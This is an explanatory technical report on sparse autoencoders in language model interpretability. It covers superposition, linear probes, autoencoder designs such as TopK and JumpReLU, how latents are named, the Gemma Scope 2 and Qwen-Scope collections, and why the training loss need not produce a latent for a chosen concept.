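# Sparse autoencoders and the search for chosen concepts in language model activations

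## Activations, features and two ways to look for a concept

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts that a person can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internals. Interpretability researchers began using it on language models in 2023. It is trained without labels marking which properties of a text matter, so people examine and name the parts afterwards.

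This suits someone who wants to explore a model without knowing what they will find. Other people already have a property in mind. They may want to know whether a model registers a request as harmful, or whether its answer reflects the evidence in the prompt or only what it would have replied without that evidence. Whether a sparse autoencoder can help them depends on how language models store information.

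### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this point as lying at various distances along thousands of directions at once.

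A layer offers more than one place to take such a list from. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write out the arithmetic for a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The residual stream is the running sum of everything these blocks have produced so far:

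r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) and m(i) are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP at layer i. The MLP also computes an intermediate list of its own, and the entries of that list are what people usually mean by the model's neurons.

The obvious way to read an activation is to take one neuron at a time, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. Sometimes this works, but often the neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

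There is no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, and puts the residual stream in the same class. If you apply a random invertible linear transformation to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate holds a different number. MLP neurons are different because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis.

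### Features as directions

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, directions are the natural next candidate. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that the activation is a weighted sum of the directions for whatever features are present. With x for the activation, W₁, W₂ and so on for the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on for how strongly each feature is present:

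x = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + f₃W₃ + …

Elhage and colleagues split this into the claim that activations decompose into features that a person can understand independently of each other, and the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction. The step from features to activation has to be linear, but the features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

The oldest evidence that models store features as directions comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Efficiency is another reason to expect directions. A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so if an earlier layer stores a feature as a direction, a later neuron can detect it in a single step.

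One case first looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis. Researchers had trained a model on the moves of the board game Othello and wanted to read the state of the board from its activations. They first looked for black and white pieces. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a linear readout sufficed once they looked for "one's own" and "the opponent's" pieces instead. Ownership differs from colour because a black piece is one's own on black's turns and the opponent's on white's, so the direction for "own" points to black only half of the time.

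Other exceptions are real. The same review accepts work by Engels and colleagues as convincing proof that some features in language models need several dimensions, but it keeps the hypothesis as a "useful simplification". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that much interpretability research still assumes some version of the hypothesis, often without stating it.

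### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the usual explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated features, which directions alone do not explain. On this account, the model represents more features than its activation has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles and have to overlap.

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions, A, B and C, are like clock hands of length 1 pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. In coordinates, A is (0, 1), B is (0.87, −0.5) and C is (−0.87, −0.5). We read off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which measures how far the activation lies along it.

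| Features present (each at strength 1) | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the readings for B and C are half a unit below zero, an error called interference. A ReLU, a standard neural network component that sets negative numbers to zero, removes this error completely. When two features are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. Both coordinates are also polysemantic, because the vertical one rises with A and falls with B and C, while the horizontal one rises with B and falls with C.

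In the clock-face example, a tool for undoing superposition has to choose between combinations of features that produce the same activation. The activation (0.87, 0.5) could come from A and B at strength 1, or from A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1. Sparse autoencoders rely on a preference for explanations with few active features, which selects A and B alone as long as strengths cannot be negative. Searching for sparse solutions can also recover features from fewer dimensions. In the theoretical models that the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) covers, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A search for sparse solutions can succeed with a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to the number of active features.

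Real activations have far more dimensions than a clock face, which has two. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained a network to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

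Four years later, this question is still open. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of superposition have assumed sparse and uncorrelated features, whereas the properties of real text are correlated. Polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several features, doesn't prove superposition either. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both, even though there are enough dimensions to keep the features separate. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways that polysemanticity and superposition can occur separately.

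Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the superposition account, argued against it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. One of his examples is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. In his view, a neuron has one central meaning and comes to respond to related things, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" starts responding to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately)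 have one main function, about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Some observers compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023. The blogger thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that this is not a like-for-like comparison. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a closer one, reporting that with modern tools Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

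Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost fully for its behaviour on a set of subject–verb agreement tasks, and that using sparse autoencoder features instead does not clearly reduce the number needed. This result is only about how many neurons are needed, so a person might still be unable to say what each one means.

For someone looking for a chosen concept, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because a neuron can respond to a single clear concept that isn't the chosen one. One of Cammarata's own examples is a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version, a specific concept that anyone is unlikely to be looking for. He also expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure than the word "deception" suggests.

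### Concepts, features and latents

This report distinguishes concepts, features and latents, which are easy to confuse. A *concept* is a property that a person can state and label, such as "this text is in French". A *feature* is a property that the model represents. Under the linear hypothesis, the model usually represents a feature as a direction. A *latent* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, with a direction that the autoencoder has learned.

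Papers use the word "feature" inconsistently. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses it for the value of a single unit of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) is stricter and defines a latent as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. They do this for large numbers of latents; that paper's own experiments draw on 425,984, about 16,000 for each of 26 layers.

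A model's features can differ from human concepts because nothing requires the model to divide up the world as people do. *MonoQPM* (2026) cites robust evidence that neural networks rely on features fundamentally different from those that humans use. A feature can also seem unfamiliar because the observer lacks the relevant concept. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction looks like a jumble to that researcher, even though it has one precise meaning.

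The definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues rejected the definition "any property that humans understand", because a model that predicts protein folding might discover a chemical structure that nobody knows yet. They provisionally defined a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

Features and latents also do not always correspond one to one. To keep the mathematics tractable, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, but it acknowledges that trained autoencoders violate this assumption.

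Finding a latent that detects a chosen concept therefore depends on luck, because the model has to represent something close to the concept and the autoencoder has to learn a latent for it.

### Labels first, or names afterwards

The older way to look for a concept starts from labels. Suppose the concept is "this text is in French". A researcher collects texts, marks each one 1 if it is French and 0 if it is not, runs them through the model and records the activation x at some layer. The researcher then fits a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form

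p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the text is French. The dot product w·x measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the resulting score z into a number between 0 and 1: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a score of −2 about 0.12. For an example with label y, the penalty is

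−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Training adjusts w and b to make the average penalty as small as possible. At the end, w is a direction that stands for the concept, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) puts it for this same example of French.

Some probes are simpler or more restricted. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons whose average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is the cat direction. In practice, researchers usually subtract the average for texts without cats to remove what all texts share. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to k neurons and varied k to see how many neurons a model spreads a given property across. Probes can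 also track how a model changes during training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work that applied them to successive snapshots of a model and found that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in training.

A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the concept in a form that a linear classifier can read, but not that the model uses that information. The probe also learns to predict the labels, which may not capture exactly what the researcher meant. For example, if all the French texts are recipes, w may point towards cooking. Still, the concept enters the training directly through the labels, and a researcher who notices the problem can add French texts about other subjects.

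An unsupervised method works in the opposite order. Researchers run a lot of ordinary text through the model and record the activations, without labels. They then train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few directions, drawn from a long list that it learns during training. On the clock face, this would mean starting from scattered points and working out that the hands are at twelve, four and eight. Afterwards, people or another language model read the texts that activate each latent and describe what they seem to share.

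The descriptions can be very good, and nobody has to think of them in advance. But they are added only after training has fixed the directions, so a concept that someone chose beforehand may not have a matching direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) mentions growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods, which would be surprising if the wanted direction were always among those they learned.

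## How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of numbers, one for each latent, and a decoder, which uses that list to rebuild the activation. The list is much longer than the activation, but almost all of its entries are zero. For example, the language model Qwen3-1.7B has activations of 2,048 numbers. The autoencoders that the Qwen team trained on it for *Qwen-Scope* (2026) have about 32,000 latents, and at most 50 or 100 of them, depending on the version, are active on any one token.

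### One pass through the autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where x is the activation, z is the list of latent strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. The computation has four steps:

1. Subtract b_pre, a learned vector that is the same for every activation. The latents then only have to describe how this activation differs from a common starting point.
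2. Multiply the result by the encoder matrix W_enc, which has one row for each latent, and add the offsets b_enc. This gives each latent a score.
3. Apply the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. The latents that still have a positive number are the active ones.
4. Multiply each active latent's direction, a column of the decoder matrix W_dec, by the latent's strength. Add up the results and add b_pre back.

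Whatever is left when we subtract x̂ from x is the reconstruction error.

Each encoder row, together with its offset, has the same form as the linear probe w·x + b. Instead of fitting labels, training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second term adds up the strengths of all the latents and multiplies the total by λ, a constant the researcher chooses. A high λ produces short lists of active latents and poor reconstructions, and a low λ does the opposite. Both terms depend only on activations and the autoencoder's weights. Training therefore favours any latent that helps rebuild activations while adding little to the second term, whether or not it matches something a person would like to find.

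Some papers leave out step 1, often without changing the result. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) subtract the vector during training and afterwards fold it into the encoder's offsets. This works because W_enc(x − b) + b_enc equals W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b). Other public autoencoders, including those that *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines, keep the subtraction as a separate step, so anyone who loads a public autoencoder has to check whether to subtract the vector first.

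### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and there are no biases. This autoencoder uses a rule called TopK instead of a penalty on the strengths. TopK keeps the k latents with the highest scores and sets the others to zero. Here k is 1.

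| Activation | Score of first latent | Score of second latent | Score of third latent | Latent kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | third | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | first | (2, 0) | 0.25 |

For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the third latent's score is 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0. Multiplying its direction by 2.0 gives (1.2, 1.6), so one latent rebuilds the activation exactly. The activation (2, 0.5) doesn't lie along any of the three directions. The first latent has the highest score and rebuilds the 2 but leaves out the 0.5, so the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. A property of the text that showed up only in that 0.5 would be in the activation but not in the list of latents.

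Allowing two latents would make the reconstruction worse in this case. The first and third latents have the highest scores, and they add up to 2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.96, 1.28), with a squared error of about 1.53. Their directions overlap, so the encoder counts the shared part twice. The first latent at 2 and the second at 0.5 would rebuild the activation exactly, but the simple encoder ranks the second latent last.

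Training can reduce this problem if the encoder can have different weights from the decoder. Early autoencoders often made them share weights. Gao et al. and McDougall et al. start with matching weights but let them diverge during training.

### Ways of keeping the list short

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small. But training changes the weights in many small steps, and a small change in a latent's strength usually leaves L0 the same, so L0 doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The first autoencoders for language models instead used the L1 penalty in the formula above, because changing any latent's strength, even slightly, changes the sum of the strengths.

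The L1 penalty makes the strengths of active latents too low, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose only the third latent is active on (1.2, 1.6), with strength s, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then (2 − s)² + 0.4s, which is lowest at s = 1.8. The latent's direction fits the activation perfectly, but its strength is 10% too low. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

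TopK removes the L1 penalty, so Gao and colleagues train with the squared error alone and set L0 directly by choosing k. They tested for shrinkage by holding the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, these strengths were on average higher than the ones the encoder had produced, as expected if L1 had lowered the encoder's values. TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. However, correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the two designs, so ReLU autoencoders had other faults besides shrinkage.

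TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by ranking scores across a whole batch. With 4,096 activations in a batch and k set to 32, the autoencoder keeps the 131,072 highest scores, wherever they occur. Some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. The start-of-text marker, whose activation contains little information, used very few. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch.

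JumpReLU, which came out a few months before BatchTopK, gives each latent its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observed in *Jumping Ahead* that a latent's score is often slightly above zero even when its feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets these false alarms through. Suppose a latent scores 0.3 when the feature is absent and 2.0 when it is present. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.5 removes the false alarm but also reduces the 2.0 to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 turns the 0.3 into zero and leaves the 2.0 unchanged.

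Rajamanoharan and colleagues also penalise L0 itself. To make up for the missing signal, they look at the scores within a narrow window around each threshold. These are the cases that a slightly higher threshold would switch off, so they show how much worse the reconstruction would be and how many fewer latents would be active. A researcher can't set L0 directly with this method and has to try several values of λ to get the L0 they want. McDougall and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that grows as the number of active latents moves further above or below a target.

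A Matryoshka autoencoder makes several reconstructions of the same activation, each from a longer section of the list of latents, as described in *VFUSE* (2026). One might use the first 2,000 latents, the next the first 8,000, and the last all of them. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the first latents tend to learn broad properties because they also have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, while later ones tend to learn more specific properties. The design is meant to reduce absorption, in which a latent for a general property stays inactive on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. Changing the sparsity rule alone doesn't solve this, since *A is for Absorption* (2024) found the same pattern in a small artificial test with BatchTopK.

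In large autoencoders of every type, many latents stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Starting the encoder with the decoder's weights helps, as does an extra loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild the part of the activation that the active latents missed. With both, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

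Comparisons between these designs mostly measure reconstruction at a given L0, and the results depend on the model. BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU at every tested sparsity level on GPT-2 Small. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it still reconstructed activations more accurately, but when Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK degraded its predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0. Good reconstruction isn't enough to make an autoencoder useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for each possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

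Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and an earlier design called Gated, and found them about equally easy to interpret. The newer rules make the reconstruction more accurate for the same number of latents, but there is little sign that they make a typical latent more meaningful to a person.

### How latents get their names

Researchers name latents only after training, based on the passages that activate them most. With tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary, they usually do this with a language model.

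In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons to describe latents and score the descriptions. GPT-4 is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses only the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means the description is no help.

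They published the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, in the arbitrary order in which training had left them:

| Description by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions that a subject or object performs | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
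| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

All five descriptions sound plausible, but the second did slightly worse than no description. The fourth scored highest even though it lists several unrelated things, so a high score doesn't show that a latent has a single meaning.

McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test. A language model reads some passages on which the latent is active and some on which it isn't, and writes an explanation of the latent. It then gets the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out those that activate the latent. Latents active on fewer tokens tended to score slightly better.

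Scores like these can be high even when an explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still gets a high score. The explanation has high recall because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but low precision because the latent is inactive on most other uses of "stop". The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. Measuring precision properly requires checking many passages that fit the explanation but might not activate the latent.

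As an alternative that needs less compute, Gao and colleagues tried describing each latent as a set of short word patterns with gaps. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one latent, but both were close to 0.05 for another. The method can express only simple patterns, so a poor result may mean that the latent responds to something more abstract or that it has no clear meaning.

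The choice of passages also affects the description, because the passages on which a latent is most active may have an obvious theme that the weaker cases lack. Gao and colleagues looked at randomly chosen passages that activated their latents and found that a large fraction did not yet fit a single meaning well enough, especially for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes struggle to find patterns that depend on the previous or next word. The standard procedure also gives the model that writes the descriptions no information about how a latent affects the output.

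Researchers can correct a latent's name by checking how removing the latent changes the model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues studied a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other latents respond to apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". Removing the first latent from the activation mainly makes the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, so "apostrophe before an s", as in "let's" or a possessive, might be a better name than "apostrophe".

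A latent's name is therefore a hypothesis, based on a sample of text, about when the latent is active. New text or an experiment on the model can contradict it. Some researchers make this uncertainty explicit. For example, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a latent that is active on "deer" in "one deer" as one that "perhaps denotes the grammatical singular". Public lists of latents rarely include such qualifications, so someone who searches one for "deception" or "harmful request" should treat a match as a candidate to test.

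A researcher can search for a concept using examples instead of reading the latents' names. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual method: collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, run both sets through the encoder, and find the latents whose average strength differs most between the two sets. Like a probe, this method needs labels, but it uses them only to choose among existing latents.

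### From apostrophes to tasks

Gao and colleagues trace the idea of learning a dictionary from unlabeled data to 1996 work by Olshausen and Field, which became influential in image processing.

Cunningham and colleagues applied it in 2023 to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Besides apostrophes, they found latents that were active only on full stops, on the word "the" or on line breaks. Their latents had higher description scores than neurons, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. It is hard to say whether the autoencoders work less well there or the latents are harder to describe from the input text alone.

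They also tested whether the latents affect what a model does. The model completed sentences in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, while the researchers replaced latent strengths with those from a sentence about Vanessa. They needed fewer edits to change the model's predictions this way than when they edited principal components. This shows that some latents isolate information that the model uses, at least for a simple task that researchers had already studied.

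In the same year, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues used its ReLU design as their baseline. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied features from a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues report that Templeton's team trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were still alive at the end of training.

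Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. Its reconstructions still left out a lot. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage to GPT-4's predictions with the damage from setting all the activations at that layer to zero. They consider this measure misleading because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

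Latents can also represent something more abstract than a word or a topic. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that represent the task a model is carrying out. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model can infer that the task is to give opposites and answer "slow".

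Earlier research had shown that a single vector can represent such a task. Researchers get this task vector by averaging the activations at the arrows in many prompts for the same task. If they add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model still does the task. Changing a model's behaviour in this way is called steering.

Kharlapenko and colleagues first tried putting task vectors for the language model Gemma 1 2B through an autoencoder. On average, more than ten latents were active, most of them unrelated to the task, and the rebuilt vector steered the model less well than the original. This was partly because a task vector is an average over many activations, while the autoencoder had learned to rebuild individual ones.

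They then developed a method they call task vector cleaning. It starts with the latent strengths from the encoder, rebuilds the task vector from them and uses it to steer the model on prompts without examples. It then adjusts the strengths to make the correct answers more likely, with an L1 penalty that pushes unnecessary latents to zero. In Gemma 1 2B and the other models they tested, this removed up to 70% of the active latents while maintaining or improving the effect on the task.

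Some of the remaining latents, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, are active just before the result of a task appears. In ordinary text, a latent for opposites is active on the "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, almost 90% of these features' total activity was on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. Steering with one of them usually improved a single task. The main exceptions were groups of similar tasks. Translation tasks, for example, share a general translation latent and need another to specify the language.

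They also found latents that are active earlier in the prompt, where an example of the task has just been completed. Switching off the directions of these task-detection latents also switched off the task-execution latents, which suggests that the first group activates the second.

These results are good evidence that autoencoders can learn abstract latents without labels. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues used labels to find those latents, starting with known tasks, prompts sorted by task, and the correct answers. They also chose tasks for which a steering vector already existed, so they had reason to believe the model represented what they were looking for.

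### Public collections

Training autoencoders for every layer of a large model is expensive, so most researchers use ones others have published. They can then search only the latents in the collection they choose. Two large collections appeared in 2025 and 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* came out on 19 December 2025 and covers the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It has separate JumpReLU autoencoders, trained with the Matryoshka method, for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with TopK autoencoders for the residual stream of seven Qwen models. Two of these are available in narrow and wide versions and have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

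| Collection | Language models | Layers | Width (number of latents) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | the same five | four per model | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m (residual stream only) | 10, 50, 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | all | 32k | 50, 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | all | 64k | 50, 100 |
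| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-27B | all | 80k | 50, 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all | 32k | 50 |
| Qwen-Scope | the same two | all | 128k | 100 |

The L0 values for Gemma Scope 2 are rounded targets. The autoencoders' documentation gives ranges, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* lists as roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150.

Both collections include autoencoders for models trained further to follow instructions. For every Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues further trained the original version's autoencoders on chat conversations in which the instruction-following model had written the answers. In *Qwen-Scope*, only the autoencoders for Qwen3.5-27B come from an instruction-following model. The difference matters to someone looking for a concept like "this request is harmful", because ordinary web text contains few requests to a chatbot.

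Each autoencoder covers only one place in one model. The seven Qwen models have 272 layers in total, with two autoencoders per layer, so the collection contains 544 autoencoders. A researcher checking whether Qwen3-8B has a latent for some concept could search 72 of them, and a latent missing from one may well exist in another.

Researchers have no agreed way to pick the best dictionary. McDougall and colleagues found that wider autoencoders and higher L0 values improved reconstruction in Gemma 3 1B but had little effect on how well a language model could describe the latents. They also note that researchers have not settled on a reliable measure of the quality of an autoencoder or its latents.

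## Why the training objective does not single out a chosen concept

Suppose a researcher wants a latent for "this text is legal". The argument that a well-trained sparse autoencoder may not have one goes as follows:

1. No term in the loss refers to legal texts, so a dictionary gets no credit for containing that concept.
2. Different dictionaries can have exactly the same loss, and some of them lack the concept.
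3. A dictionary that lacks the concept can even have a lower loss than one that contains it.
4. A low loss is therefore no evidence that any latent matches the concept.

Step 1 follows from the formula in the previous section. A small example proves steps 2 and 3.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a model represents "legal" as the direction (1, 0) and "formal" as (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. If every text in the training data has both properties or neither, the activation is (1, 1) for legal, formal texts and (0, 0) for all others.

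One autoencoder has a separate latent for each direction. Another has a single latent that points halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71). At a strength of 1.41, the square root of 2, this merged latent rebuilds (1, 1) by itself.

| Dictionary | Active latents (L0) | Sum of strengths (L1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal" and "formal" separate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

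With λ set to 0.1, the L1 penalty is 0.2 for the separate latents and 0.14 for the merged latent. Shrinkage lowers the strengths a little in both cases but doesn't change the ranking. The merged latent also has a lower error under TopK with k set to 1, because the autoencoder with separate latents can then rebuild only one of the two coordinates, which leaves a squared error of 1. With k set to 2, both dictionaries have the same error, as do many others, since any two directions on either side of (1, 1) can add up to it. The merged version still frees a latent for something else.

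Labels for "legal" and "formal" would be identical on this data, so a probe couldn't tell the two concepts apart either. The problem is more serious when two concepts agree on most texts but not all. Suppose that, of the texts with at least one of the properties, 98% have both, 1% are legal but informal (a lawyer's text message) and 1% are formal but not legal (a wedding invitation). The labels differ on 2% of these texts, and a probe could learn from the difference.

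Separate latents for "legal" and "formal" still reconstruct every activation exactly, with an average L0 and an average L1 of 1.98 each. An autoencoder with three latents, for "legal and formal", "legal but informal" and "formal but not legal", also reconstructs every activation exactly, with an L0 of 1 and an average L1 of 1.41. A ReLU encoder can compute these latents. For "legal but informal", for example, it subtracts the formal coordinate from the legal one. The three-latent dictionary has the lower loss, but none of its latents is active on all the legal texts and only those.

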